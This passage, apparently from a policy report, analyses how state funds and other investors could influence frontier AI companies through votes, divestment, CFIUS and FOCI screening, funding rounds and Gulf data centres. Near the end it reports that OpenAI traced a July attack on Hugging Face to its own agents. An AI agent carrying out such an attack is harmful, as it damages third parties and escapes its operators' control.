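The estimate for item 11 assumes that all 8.36 billion Class B votes went against the proposal. Shareholders cast about 12.37 billion votes in total, which leaves 4.01 billion from other shares. The 744 million votes in favour are 18.5 per cent of that remainder. Alphabet does not publish results by class, so the assumption could be slightly wrong, but no plausible correction would produce a majority.

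Other shareholders also rejected item 11, by more than four to one, so the founders did not defeat it on their own. It needed another 1.26 billion votes for a majority of the non-Class B total, about thirteen times the 97.6 million voting shares that Norway's fund held at the end of 2025. By contrast, almost everyone outside Class B supported the proposal for one vote per share, and the insiders defeated it.

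The fund also supported item 11 on narrow grounds. Its published reason was that Alphabet disclosed less than a financial investor needs. Under its guidelines, the fund does not support proposals that appear to impose a strategy or prescribe detailed methods. Item 11 would have produced a report, which Google could have published without giving up any government customer. At the same meeting the fund voted to re-elect Larry Page and Sergey Brin, although it opposed the share structure that gives them control.

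*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* credits the audit committee proposal with influencing the company, because Alphabet created a Risk and Compliance Committee in October 2025 and cited that committee when opposing the proposal. The dates alone do not show that the proposal had this effect, since the committee existed eight months before the vote and Alphabet may have wanted it for other reasons.

At Meta's 2026 meeting, Norges Bank Investment Management voted for proposals requesting reports on human rights checks and on data protection in AI chatbots. It opposed a proposal for a report on the use of outside data to develop AI. The fund also voted to re-elect Mark Zuckerberg, who had enough votes to defeat any of these proposals.

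The fund also lost at Microsoft, even though Microsoft has no controlling shareholder. In December 2025 it supported a proposal for a report on the risks of operating in countries with serious human rights problems, and opposed the re-election of Satya Nadella, who is both chairman and chief executive. Shareholders rejected the proposal and re-elected him.

NRK, the Norwegian public broadcaster, examined how Norway's sovereign wealth fund had voted on nearly 29,000 proposals at 850 technology companies since 2013. The fund had backed 89.8 per cent of board proposals and opposed 54.6 per cent of shareholder proposals, according to MojaNorwegia's *Norweski gigant pod ostrzałem. Najsłynniejszy fundusz świata blokował rozwój?* (2026). Digi.no's *Å ikke velge er også et valg* notes that some of the proposals it opposed were requests for information about the ethics and risks of AI. Carine Smith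 Ihenacho, who is responsible for the fund's voting, answered that boards know their companies best and that shareholder proposals are sometimes too detailed or serve particular groups.

The fund prefers private dialogue, which may achieve things that vote counts don't show. But according to a commentary in Digi.no, dialogue loses much of its force if the company knows that the investor will vote with the board anyway. That seems right about bargaining, though Alphabet could not have assumed the fund's support in 2026, when the fund opposed the board on executive pay and three shareholder proposals.

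American disclosure rules also limit how hard a larger investor can press a company in private. Anyone who owns more than 5 per cent of a listed company's voting class must report it. Investors who do not seek to change or influence control can use a short form, Schedule 13G. Others must file Schedule 13D, which requires them to disclose their plans and keep that disclosure up to date.

In February 2025 SEC staff warned that an investor could lose the right to file the short disclosure form, Schedule 13G, by pressuring management, for example by making its vote for directors depend on a policy change. Norway's stakes in the large technology companies are too small for this to matter. A 1 per cent stake in Anthropic, like the one reported for GIC, would be about 1.5 per cent of the Class A shares if it were all in that class. But investors who agree to act together count as one, so four funds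 of that size acting together would exceed the 5 per cent threshold.

### Selling, and threatening to sell

A shareholder whose demands fail can sell its shares once any restriction on sales has expired. A sale puts pressure on the company if it raises the company's cost of capital, the return investors demand for supplying money. The finance professors Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen modelled this effect in *The Impact of Impact Investing*. When some investors refuse a company's shares, others must hold more of them and want a higher return for the extra risk. If the shares move closely with the rest of the market, the buyers can reduce that risk by selling similar shares, so they demand less extra return.

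For companies about as volatile as the market, a simple version of this reasoning gives:

rise in the cost of capital ≈ *P* × *s*/(1 − *s*) × *d* × (1 − *ρ*²)

Here *P* is the extra yearly return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, *s* is the fraction of invested wealth whose owners refuse to hold the target companies' shares, *d* is those companies' fraction of the market, and *ρ* is the correlation between their returns and other companies' returns.

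Norway's fund owns about 1.5 per cent of the world's listed shares. If it sold Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft, and the three made up 10 per cent of the market, their cost of capital would rise by 5 × 0.0152 × 0.1 × 0.36, or about 0.003 percentage points, assuming *P* is 5 percentage points and *ρ* is 0.8. On $10 billion of capital, that is roughly $270,000 a year. Technology shares are more volatile than the market, but doubling their variance would only double this figure. On the same assumptions, investors with about 85 per cent of all wealth would have to refuse the shares to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

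Berk and van Binsbergen likewise concluded that divestment on the scale they studied was too small to affect companies' real investment decisions. They advised socially minded investors to keep their shares and vote. *The Price of Sin* (2009), by Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk, offers some evidence to the contrary. It found that American tobacco, alcohol and gambling shares earned more than comparable ones, as one would expect if widespread avoidance raised these companies' cost of capital. But many institutions avoided those industries for decades, and a single fund selling its Alphabet shares would be a much smaller event. The higher returns may also have partly compensated investors for the risk of lawsuits.

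Publicity about a shareholder's decision to sell can hurt a company more than the sale itself. Norway's parliament sets ethical criteria for the country's sovereign wealth fund, and an independent Council on Ethics used to recommend which companies to exclude. After Norges Bank, the central bank, made the final decision, the council published its reasoning in full.

Ola Mestad, a former chairman of the council, told El País in *Un faro moral entre tiburones financieros* (2026) that Walmart had ignored the council's questions about human rights violations in its supply chains. In 2006 the fund announced that it was selling its shares. After the news reached the front page of the *Wall Street Journal*, Norway's ambassador received calls and Walmart sought a meeting with the finance minister. Exclusion got the company's attention, but this does not show that working conditions changed.

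Norway has since held back from using this power against the largest technology companies. In August 2025 the fund excluded Caterpillar, whose bulldozers Israel had used in the Palestinian territories. Leading US Republicans called for visa restrictions on the fund's executives and punitive tariffs on Norway, according to Business Standard's *Norway halts ethical divestment rules for $2.1 trn sovereign wealth fund*. On 4 November Norway's parliament suspended the council's work on exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules.

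The Irish Times' *Norway suspends $2.1tn oil fund’s ethics rules* (2025) reported that Jens Stoltenberg, the finance minister, explained the suspension by saying the rules could have forced the fund to sell Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet over their work for Israel. The council had planned to examine technology companies soon. The seven largest American technology companies made up more than 15 per cent of the fund's shares, and the fund pays for about a quarter of Norway's annual budget. Selling them would have changed the fund's risks far more than the companies' own.

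Some opposition politicians suspected another motive: that the government feared Donald Trump's anger and even a seizure of the fund's assets in the United States, which make up more than half of its total. Fouche reported in *La Norvège est confrontée à un dilemme concernant la transparence des désinvestissements* that the government firmly denied this. The two explanations are compatible, and either would make a threat to sell less believable.

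The fund made no ethical divestments between the suspension and mid-October 2026, according to MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny*. The commission then proposed to end the council's right to recommend exclusions, leaving it to analyse the risk of serious violations. ABC Color's *El líder del Consejo Ético que controla al fondo petrolero noruego amenaza* (2026) reported that the council's chairman, Svein Richard Brandtzæg, said he would resign if the government adopted the plan. The government expects to present its own proposals in spring 2027. Until then, Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft have little reason to expect Norway to sell their shares over a military contract.

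## How the United States screens foreign government investors

An AI company could grant a state fund rights that ordinary shareholders lack, such as a board observer seat or regular briefings from the company's engineers. The United States government can then use CFIUS, the Treasury-chaired committee that reviews foreign purchases, to stop the fund from exercising those rights. CFIUS can clear a purchase, attach conditions, or refer it to the president, who can forbid it or order the investor to sell. Investors can challenge such an order in court only on narrow grounds.

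Most filings with CFIUS are voluntary. But its power to review a purchase never expires, as Mondaq's *Observations On The CFIUS Known Investor Program* points out, so an investor that should have filed may face a forced sale years later. Investors can file a short declaration, which CFIUS assesses within 30 days, or a full notice. A notice starts a 45-day review, which CFIUS can follow with a 45-day investigation, and the president then has 15 days to decide.

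### What counts as control

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any purchase that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. The federal regulation *§ 800.208 Control* (eCFR) defines control as the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses that power. These matters include significant contracts, the appointment of senior managers and the company's policies on technical secrets.

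The size of the stake matters less than the rights attached to it. In the regulation's examples, an investor with 7 per cent of a company controls it if the investor can terminate the company's significant contracts, and so does an investor with 9 per cent that can veto the dismissal of senior executives. An investor with 13 per cent and one of seven board seats does not control the company. A state fund that negotiated a right to cancel an AI company's main military contract would therefore control the company for CFIUS's purposes, even if the fund owned very few shares.

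Funds can also gain control by acting together. Suppose five unrelated foreign investors each own a tenth of a company and an American owns the other half. The five control the company if they have an arrangement to vote as a bloc, but not if each votes independently. CFIUS also considers whether several investors belong to the same government, which would matter if MGX and another Abu Dhabi fund both bought shares.

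Investors can keep some protections without gaining control. They may buy extra shares to avoid dilution, block a sale of all of the company's assets, or block changes to the rights of their own share class. These rights protect the value of the investment but give no say over how the company runs its business.

### Three rights that bring small stakes under review

Rules that the Federal Register (2020) published extended CFIUS's reach to some investments that fall short of control. They apply to businesses that deal in critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. Under the text in FindLaw's *§ 31.800.211 Covered investment*, CFIUS can review a stake of any size in such a business if it gives the investor one of these rights:

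1. Access to material technical information that is not public.
2. A seat on the board, an observer seat, or the right to nominate a director.
3. Involvement in substantive decisions about critical technology, sensitive data or critical infrastructure, "other than through voting of shares".

Technical information includes the methods a company needs to develop or test a critical technology, but not its financial results. Involvement includes the right to advise the people who make a decision, not just the right to veto it.

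An official example reproduced on CustomsMobile, a trade regulations website, shows how little the size of a stake matters. In it, CFIUS clears a foreign investor's purchase of 4 per cent of a sensitive business, which comes with an observer seat. A year later, the investor buys another 5 per cent but gains no new rights, so the second purchase is not a covered investment even though it is larger.

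An AI company does not automatically count as a sensitive business. It can qualify through critical technology, but that mostly means items on the government's export control lists, and a trained model may or may not be on them. It is unclear whether an order aimed at particular models, like the one in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's, would make those models critical technology. A company can also qualify through the health, financial or other sensitive data it holds, usually on more than a million people. SpaceX clearly qualifies because it makes rockets and runs satellites, so its merger with xAI left HUMAIN and QIA with shares in a company covered by the rules.

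The restrictions also apply to investments made through somebody else's fund. According to the eCFR, a foreign investor in an American-managed fund can avoid CFIUS review only if it does not control the fund and gets none of the three rights.

### When a state fund must file

A state fund must file if a single foreign state holds at least 49 per cent of the fund's votes and the fund acquires at least 25 per cent of the votes in an American business. eCFR's *§ 800.244 Substantial interest* sets both thresholds. GIC, Temasek and QIA meet the 49 per cent threshold because their governments own them entirely. MGX's position is less certain because G42, one of its founders, also has private shareholders.

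None of these funds holds close to 25 per cent of an AI company. At Anthropic, a fund would need just over half of the Class A shares to have 25 per cent of the general votes, and those shares would have cost about $360 billion at the offer price.

eCFR's *§ 800.401 Mandatory declarations* also requires a filing, whatever the size of the stake, if the investor would gain control or one of the three rights and the American company has critical technology that it would need a licence to export to the investor's home country. The parties must file at least 30 days before they complete the purchase, or face a penalty of up to the value of the transaction.

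Investors from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom who meet certain conditions are exempt from these filings and from the review of small stakes, but CFIUS can still review a purchase that gives them control. Investors from the Gulf states, Singapore and Norway do not qualify for this exemption.

### Two ways to buy 3 per cent

Suppose a fund wholly owned by a Gulf state wants to buy 3 per cent of a private American AI company. The company would need a licence to export some of its technology to the fund's country. The fund could ask for an observer seat and quarterly technical briefings along with the shares, or it could buy only the shares.

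| | Shares, observer seat and briefings | Shares only |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the company | No | No |
| Rights that allow CFIUS to review the stake | Observer seat; technical information | None |
| Filing under the 25 per cent test | Not required | Not required |
| Filing because of the export licence | Required | Not required |
| Minimum wait before completing the purchase | 30 days, unless CFIUS clears it sooner | None |
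| Claim on profits and sale value | 3 per cent | 3 per cent |

The fund gets the same financial return with or without an observer seat and briefings, so these have to be worth the trouble of a review. CFIUS would ask who runs the fund, what its government wants and what business it does with China. The committee might clear the purchase only if the fund gave up the seat and the briefings.

Delay can cost the investor even more. Review of a full notice can take 105 days, roughly the time between Anthropic's Series G in February 2026 and its Series H in May. A 3 per cent stake cost $11.4 billion at the February valuation and about $29 billion at the May valuation. A company with more demand than shares to sell also has little reason to wait for an investor that needs government approval.

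Buying shares alone can be profitable. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* put MGX's gain from Anthropic's listing at $20 billion. A gain of that size would require a stake of at least 1.5 per cent at Anthropic's first-day closing value.

### What this leaves for influence over safety

The rights that trigger a review are almost exactly the ones a state would need to influence safety. If Singapore wanted Anthropic to test more thoroughly whether its models could help people make biological weapons, GIC would first have to know which tests the company ran and how the models performed, which is technical information. It would also need to raise its concerns before a release, and an observer seat would give it regular opportunities to do so. A promise to consult GIC before releasing a model would count as involvement in a decision about critical technology, assuming the model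 qualifies.

The law does not forbid any of these rights, and CFIUS could approve them. But CFIUS assesses whether the investor threatens national security, so wanting stricter testing would help GIC little. The rules treat a request for test results the same way whether the investor wants to make the model safer or copy it.

The rules cover every form of involvement except voting, and at Anthropic the founders' majority means that those votes cannot change the outcome. Investors with 10 per cent or less of the votes are also exempt from the control rules, but only while they hold the shares purely as a passive investment. A fund that pressed executives to change their release policy would raise doubts about whether it was still passive.

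CFIUS reviews investments, so a state can still get information from a company, or have its views heard there, without investing. For example, a data-centre partner may need technical details to do its job, and export controls rather than CFIUS would usually limit what it learns.

### Companies with classified contracts

Companies that handle classified information face a separate test of foreign ownership, control or influence, known as FOCI. An agency of the US defence department examines whether a foreign investor could gain access to secrets or interfere with classified work. Companies must report foreign investors that own 5 per cent or more of any class of shares, and foreign directors, debts and income, among other things.

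If the agency finds a problem, the company can keep its clearance by agreeing to restrictions on the foreign owner. The restrictions are stricter when the owner has more power over the company.

| Arrangement | Usual situation | What happens to the foreign owner's rights |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot appoint a director | It keeps its votes, and the board formally bars it from classified information |
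| Security control agreement | The owner can appoint a director but does not control the company | It keeps the seat, while American directors with security clearances oversee classified work |
| Special security agreement | The owner controls the company | It keeps some directors, but the company may need extra approval to see the most sensitive secrets |
| Proxy agreement or voting trust | The owner controls the company and the government wants a fuller separation | Cleared American citizens cast its votes, and it keeps its profits and a say on a few matters such as a sale |

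A proxy agreement prevents a foreign government from directing how a company carries out a military contract, even if the government owns the whole company. State funds' holdings in AI companies are far too small to require such an agreement. HUMAIN's stake in SpaceX, at less than 1 per cent, would fall below the level that companies must report.

Among frontier AI companies, these rules most clearly affect SpaceX, because it launches military and intelligence satellites. Alphabet and Microsoft sell cloud services for classified work. Anthropic and OpenAI face the test if they hold clearances themselves, but a laboratory can instead supply its models through a cleared contractor. The rules now matter less to Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the federal government had blacklisted the company in March and that the defence department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows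 off Anthropic's models.

These protections depend on knowing who the owners are, and the public did not know about some of SpaceX's investors while the company was private. The news organisation ProPublica found in 2025 that Chinese investors had bought stakes through offshore accounts, according to Today Headline's *House Democrats seek information from NASA and the Pentagon*. The stakes came to "well under $100 million", less than 0.03 per cent of the company, and the deals limited the information the investors received.

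In February 2026 two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, asked the Pentagon how much of SpaceX was owned by Chinese investors and whether the company needed FOCI restrictions or a CFIUS review. They argued that the purchase of xAI made the question more urgent (NDTV, *Pentagon Asked To Investigate Elon Musk's SpaceX For Chinese Ownership*). *Before SpaceX IPO, investors in China secretly acquired stakes* (Elliott and Kaplan, 2026) later identified an investor with ties to Chinese military contractors, after ProPublica had gone to court for the information. *Chinese Investor With Military Links Secretly Acquired SpaceX IPO Stake* (National Memo, 2026) adds that an entity linked to the Qatari royal family also bought shares. These reports show that outsiders could not easily check who owned SpaceX, but not that any of these investors influenced its decisions.

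### A faster route for known investors

President Trump's America First Investment Policy of February 2025 promised to scrutinize Chinese investment more closely and make investing easier for allies. It also welcomed passive stakes from any country if they carried no votes, board rights or access to technology. For allies, the policy ordered a "fast-track" process based on "objective standards" (Gibson Dunn, 2026). Investors would have to keep their distance from America's adversaries.

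The result is the planned Known Investor Program, which would let investors give CFIUS information about themselves before they file for review of a particular purchase. The Treasury ran a confidential pilot in 2025 and asked for public comments in February 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Treasury Department Provides Additional Information & Requests Feedback* (2026) counts 15 proposed conditions, many about ties to China and other adversaries, including where an investor's directors, factories and research are located.

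An investor would also need to have notified CFIUS of at least three covered transactions in three years and expect another within 12 months, according to Mondaq's *CFIUS Takes Steps To Implement A Known Investor Program*. Passive stakes in AI companies do not count as covered transactions, so a fund could meet this condition only through deals in which it had sought more power.

The proposed conditions do not formally limit the programme to particular countries, as Cleary Trade Watch (2026) notes, so Gulf and Singaporean funds could qualify. The law firm Pillsbury expects it to benefit mainly frequent filers from countries that CFIUS considers low risk. Fitzgerald (2026) reported in September that the government expected to start the programme in 2027. The programme could shorten the wait for investors who request an observer seat, but CFIUS could still refuse the seat or attach conditions.

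### Reviews of state investors in AI companies

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public record of CFIUS reviewing the shares of MGX, QIA, GIC or HUMAIN in Anthropic, OpenAI or xAI, or imposing conditions on them. That would be expected if the funds bought shares without special rights. CFIUS could also have approved the investments without the public knowing, because the law requires it to keep its cases confidential.

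Two earlier cases involved companies that design AI chips. In 2023, according to press reports, CFIUS made Prosperity7, a venture fund owned by Saudi Arabia's state oil company, sell its shares in the American start-up Rain AI. While CFIUS was reviewing G42's planned investment in Cerebras, a larger chip designer, the two companies changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares. CFIUS cleared the deal in March 2025. G42 was also one of Cerebras's largest customers, so it still had commercial influence over the company without voting shares.

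### Whether screening is too lax for Gulf money

Critics of Gulf investment object partly to the governments that profit from it. Biddle (2026), in *Anthropic Says We Must Stop Authoritarian AI*, contrasted Anthropic's warnings about repressive regimes with its part-ownership by Abu Dhabi, which he called a repressive dictatorship. Semafor reported that Anthropic refused Gulf money early on, partly on moral grounds. Stricter CFIUS screening for security risks would not settle the moral objection, because CFIUS does not decide whether a government deserves to make money from AI.

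Critics have security concerns about MGX because its chairman is the UAE's national security adviser and because G42 used to do business with Chinese technology companies such as Huawei, although G42 says it has cut those ties. Yet the US government accepted MGX as an owner of TikTok's American joint venture, which was set up to address fears about foreign control, and MGX received a board seat. Critics also see a conflict of interest, because in 2025 MGX paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to Trump's family.

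CFIUS's own figures partly support the critics. National Law Review's *CFIUS Releases 2025 Annual Report* shows that the committee imposed conditions in about 7 per cent of full notices in 2025, down from 23 per cent in 2022. It made 40 site visits to check compliance, about half as many as the year before, while monitoring 234 agreements.

Other figures in the same annual report suggest stricter screening. CFIUS cleared 66 per cent of short declarations in 2025, down from 78 per cent in 2024, and asked for a full notice in 26 per cent of cases, up from 15 per cent. The president also prohibited two of the transactions notified in 2025. None of these figures is specific to Gulf funds or AI. CFIUS may be imposing fewer conditions because it has become more lenient, or because investors have learned to drop sensitive rights before they file.

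Supporters of the present system can fairly argue that a small stake without board access or technical information gives Abu Dhabi very little to misuse, and that blocking MGX's purchase would have denied it a profit without removing any power over Anthropic's models. This argument is strong on formal rights but weaker on informal contact, because an executive can brief a large investor over dinner without granting it any contractual right. CFIUS would probably learn of such a briefing only if someone reported it, and the drop in site visits suggests that the committee is checking less often even where it has already imposed conditions.

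## Bargaining power from money and data centres, and the record on safety policy

An investor without a vote can still decline to invest again. A company that expects to raise more money therefore has a reason to please investors who can provide it, even in matters that no contract covers. The investor may never need to threaten to withhold money, because executives can guess which decisions would discourage it from investing and avoid them.

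An investor's bargaining power depends on what the company would lose if the investor left. If others would buy the same shares at the same price, the company would lose nothing and have no reason to give way. If the departure would make other investors hesitate, the company would have to sell a larger stake to raise the same sum.

Suppose a fund had pulled out of Anthropic's $30 billion Series G in February 2026, and the remaining investors had then cut the price they would pay by 5 per cent. The round valued Anthropic at $350 billion before the new money, so the cut would have lowered that to $332.5 billion. To raise the same $30 billion, Anthropic would have had to sell 8.3 per cent of the company instead of 7.9 per cent. The difference was worth about $1.4 billion at the original valuation, so the existing owners would have gained from any concession that kept the fund in and cost them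 less than that. Refusing a large customer for many years might cost more, but changing one line in a safety policy might cost almost nothing, so a company could be tempted to trade safety rules for money even when the investor's power is modest.

### How much Anthropic needed any one investor

GIC has put somewhat more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds. The table treats $4.5 billion as one state investor's offer in a single round, which overstates what GIC could have withheld at any one time.

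| | Series G, February 2026 | Series H, May 2026 | After the November listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the round | $30bn | $65bn | |
| Investors that led or co-led it | 7, including GIC and MGX | 10, including GIC | |
| $4.5bn as a share of the round | 15% | 7% | |
| Anthropic's cash without the round | $20.3bn | About $67bn or more | About $230bn in hand |
| $4.5bn as a share of that cash | 22% | 7% | 2% |

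The February cash figure comes from Business Today's *Anthropic IPO: $42 billion loss, $2 trillion valuation?*, which reported $20.28 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2025. The May figure is based on Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*, which reported $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June. Subtracting all $65 billion of Series H leaves about $67 billion. If some of the $65 billion arrived after June, Anthropic would have had more than $67 billion without the round.

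Anthropic also had more investors to choose from as the year went on. The Financial Times reported in January that Anthropic had doubled its Series G target from $10 billion to $20 billion because of demand, and it ultimately raised $30 billion. Without GIC, MGX and QIA, it would very probably still have passed its first target. In May, Fortune (2026) listed four lead investors and six co-leads, and GIC was the only state fund among them.

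Anthropic did not need the 2026 money to stay in business. Its operating loss for the first half of the year was $693 million, according to Mint, and Mowshowitz calculated that it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent. It wanted the money mainly to sign very large contracts for computing power. One investor described this to Semafor as "a very delicate dance" between growing too fast and going bankrupt. Semafor reported that Anthropic was spending at least $1.25 billion a month on computing, so $4.5 billion would have covered less than four months of it.

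State investors' bargaining power was probably greatest in 2025. Anthropic's revenue that year was nearly $4.6 billion and its operating loss was more than $8 billion, so it could not have kept growing without new money.

Google and Amazon have supplied far more than any state fund, under contracts that include conditions. Google has committed up to $40 billion, including $10 billion announced in April, according to KSL's *Factbox-From Amazon to Google, the deep-pocketed investors in Anthropic*. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets, and that Amazon's stake is capped at 12 per cent. These conditions concern money and ownership, but they show that an investor with enough to offer can obtain contractual terms. A revenue target might also affect safety indirectly, by making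 it more expensive to delay a release.

The November listing further weakened the state funds' bargaining power. Investors wanted several times as many shares as Anthropic offered (Reuters, *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). No state fund is on the list of buyers in the $26 billion private sale alongside the listing (NDTV Profit, *Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google Lead $26B Investment Blitz In Anthropic Pre-IPO Round*). GIC plans to stay invested, so it is not threatening to sell (CNA, *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO*, 2026).

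Anthropic still depends on outside finance through its computing suppliers. It warned in its prospectus that some of them need loans and guarantees from third parties to buy chips and build capacity. A state fund that finances those suppliers could put pressure on Anthropic without owning any of its shares.

### From refusing Saudi money to accepting Qatar's

Anthropic first had to take a position on Gulf investment in early 2024, when the administrators of the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX put the exchange's Anthropic shares up for sale. FTX had bought about 8 per cent of Anthropic for $500 million before going bankrupt in November 2022. The sale was meant to repay FTX's customers and other creditors, and brought Anthropic no cash. CNBC reported in March 2024 that Anthropic's leaders had ruled out Saudi Arabia as a buyer, citing national security, but did not plan to object to other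 state funds.

The largest buyer of FTX's stake in Anthropic, a company owned by Abu Dhabi's Mubadala, agreed to pay about $500 million for non-voting shares. Anthropic had therefore accepted one Gulf monarchy as a shareholder and refused another, Saudi Arabia, more than a year before it decided to seek Gulf money itself. The refusal cost Anthropic little because the proceeds of the sale went to FTX's creditors.

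By July 2025 Anthropic wanted Gulf money too. On 20 July Dario Amodei explained the change to employees in a Slack message, which WIRED obtained and published in part. He wrote that the Middle East had "easily $100B or more" in capital and that without it Anthropic would find it "substantially harder to stay on the frontier" (quoted in Oladimeji, 2025, *Anthropic to Seek Gulf state Investments*). His estimate is plausible, because *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy* (Roll, 2026), a study for a German research institute, reports that the five largest Saudi, Qatari and Emirati funds invested more than $110 billion in 2024.

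Amodei admitted that the investment would enrich "dictators", and told employees that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on. The Decoder pointed out that he had previously argued that democracies must set the terms on which powerful AI arrives.

According to WIRED, Amodei also wrote in the memo that the prospect of investment in later rounds could give Gulf states some "soft power" over Anthropic and make their requests harder to refuse. He was particularly worried about pressure to build large training clusters in the region, which he opposed because authoritarian governments could gain military power by controlling them. He thought Anthropic might not get the largest sums without agreeing to such requests. He proposed seeking purely financial investment, finding out how much was available without concessions, and refusing if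 investors asked for any.

This is unusually good evidence that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought investors could gain influence through the promise of future money, because he was writing to his own staff and had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger. But he was describing a risk before the investments took place, so it does not show that investors gained any influence.

Qatar's fund joined the $13 billion Series F six weeks later. Semafor's *Qatar invests in Anthropic’s record $13B funding round* (2025) cites a person familiar with the deal, who gave commercial reasons for the purchase: QIA saw Anthropic as a leader in coding and business AI, and regarded large language models as basic infrastructure, much like mobile networks. MGX followed in February 2026. According to Roll, the Gulf funds mostly do not act as direct instruments of foreign policy, although their investments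 give their governments more options abroad. He adds that outsiders cannot easily separate the funds' economic motives from their political ones because their decisions are too opaque. The funds may also compete with each other, which would help a company that wanted to refuse one of them.

Critics thought Anthropic had abandoned a principle once keeping it became expensive. Futurism's *So Much for Ethical AI* contrasted the memo with the company's founding commitment to develop AI ethically. Biddle wrote that the company was as "calculating and ethically flexible" as its competitors. Amodei replied, in effect, that a company without enough money could not stay at the frontier, where it hoped to influence how others build AI. That argument is reasonable, but it would justify accepting almost any investor. The restriction that matters is his promise to refuse concessions, which outsiders can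 check only by looking at what Anthropic did afterwards.

In May 2026, three months after MGX's first investment and in the same month as its second, Anthropic published a policy paper on competition with authoritarian governments. Biddle described it as a "full-throated embrace of data center nationalism". MGX's money had evidently not persuaded Anthropic to argue publicly for building the most important data centres in the Gulf. But the paper named China as the threat and did not mention Abu Dhabi, perhaps because Anthropic wanted to avoid offending an investor or because the Emirates are an American partner.

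### The data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi

OpenAI has been more willing to put computers in the Gulf. During President Trump's visit in May 2025, the American and Emirati governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the largest outside the United States. G42 is building a one-gigawatt section called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the software company Oracle are to operate. The first phase is 200 megawatts.

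A state that hosts an AI company's data centre has powers that do not depend on shares. It can cut off electricity, withhold permits, change the law, or send police into the building. It could, for example, threaten OpenAI with the loss of the site unless ChatGPT stopped answering questions about the ruling family. It could also try to copy a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which are needed to run it. Stealing the weights would give Abu Dhabi a copy of the model, but no influence over what OpenAI did next.

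Data centres and shares give a state bargaining power at different times. An investor has the most power before it pays, because it can still refuse. A host government often gains power once a foreign company has built something it cannot move, and the company then finds it harder to defend the terms on which it agreed to build. Economists call this the obsolescing bargain, which Raymond Vernon described in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971).

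That applies only partly in Abu Dhabi, because G42 is paying for the construction. If OpenAI and G42 ended their partnership, OpenAI would lose computing power and G42 would have expensive buildings without a main tenant. OpenAI also has alternatives. Sam Altman said in October 2025 that it had commitments totalling about 30 gigawatts, so the full Stargate UAE would be roughly 3 per cent of that. The loss would matter more if OpenAI needed the site to serve customers in the region, or if computing power were scarce elsewhere.

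The United States also has strong leverage over Abu Dhabi. AI chips become outdated within a few years, and Abu Dhabi needs American licences to import new ones. If Abu Dhabi used the site to coerce OpenAI, Washington could stop the next delivery, which makes open coercion unlikely. A quiet request, which OpenAI could easily grant, would be much less likely to provoke a response from Washington.

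### Whether shares secured the chips

Abu Dhabi appears to have got its chips through a bargain between governments. The Emirates had already promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. In the campus agreement they also promised to help fund American data centres at least as powerful as those in the Emirates. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department had approved the first sales of Nvidia chips after Abu Dhabi made plans to match them, dollar for dollar, with investment in the United States.

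A comparison between the Gulf states supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's HUMAIN to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips each. The UAE's MGX already owned shares in OpenAI by then, while HUMAIN did not invest in xAI until February 2026. Qatar, which had invested in both xAI and Anthropic, was not part of the decision. Three countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and Qatar may have had no comparable project ready. But if Washington had been rewarding shareholdings in AI companies, Saudi Arabia should have received a smaller allowance than the UAE.

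Shareholding may still have influenced the choice of partners. MGX first invested in OpenAI in 2024, before the campus existed, and in January 2025 it became a founding investor in Stargate, OpenAI's American data-centre venture. Executives who already knew each other could negotiate more easily. Washington also wanted money spent in the United States, and MGX's investment in Stargate met that demand better than its OpenAI shares did, because it paid for buildings and machines there.

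### Three safety decisions in 2026

Neither company is publicly known to have granted a state investor any right over safety, so the remaining test is whether the companies' decisions moved toward what such an investor had sought. Three decisions in 2026 changed what the companies trained or released, or the rules for doing so.

Anthropic's rewritten Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards the company requires as its models become more capable, took effect on 24 February. The previous version committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026), published in the newsletter Transformer, explained that under the new version Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the company's chief science officer, told Time that it would not help anyone if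 Anthropic stopped training while its rivals continued. Under the previous version, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

No state investor is publicly known to have asked for the change, although the timing invites suspicion because Series G had closed only 12 days earlier with money from Singapore, Abu Dhabi and Qatar. An investor hoping for a high return would probably have welcomed the change, but that includes the private investors, who supplied most of the round, and competition gave Anthropic sufficient reason to make it anyway. A policy of this kind also takes longer than 12 days to rewrite, so any pressure would have had to come before the round closed. If investors did affect the decision, it was most likely through a shared wish for faster growth, which would not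 amount to influence by a particular state.

OpenAI's pauses are harder to explain by pressure for returns, because they delayed its products. The first followed a July attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, which OpenAI traced to its own agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). On 18 August the company said it had halted some training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August.

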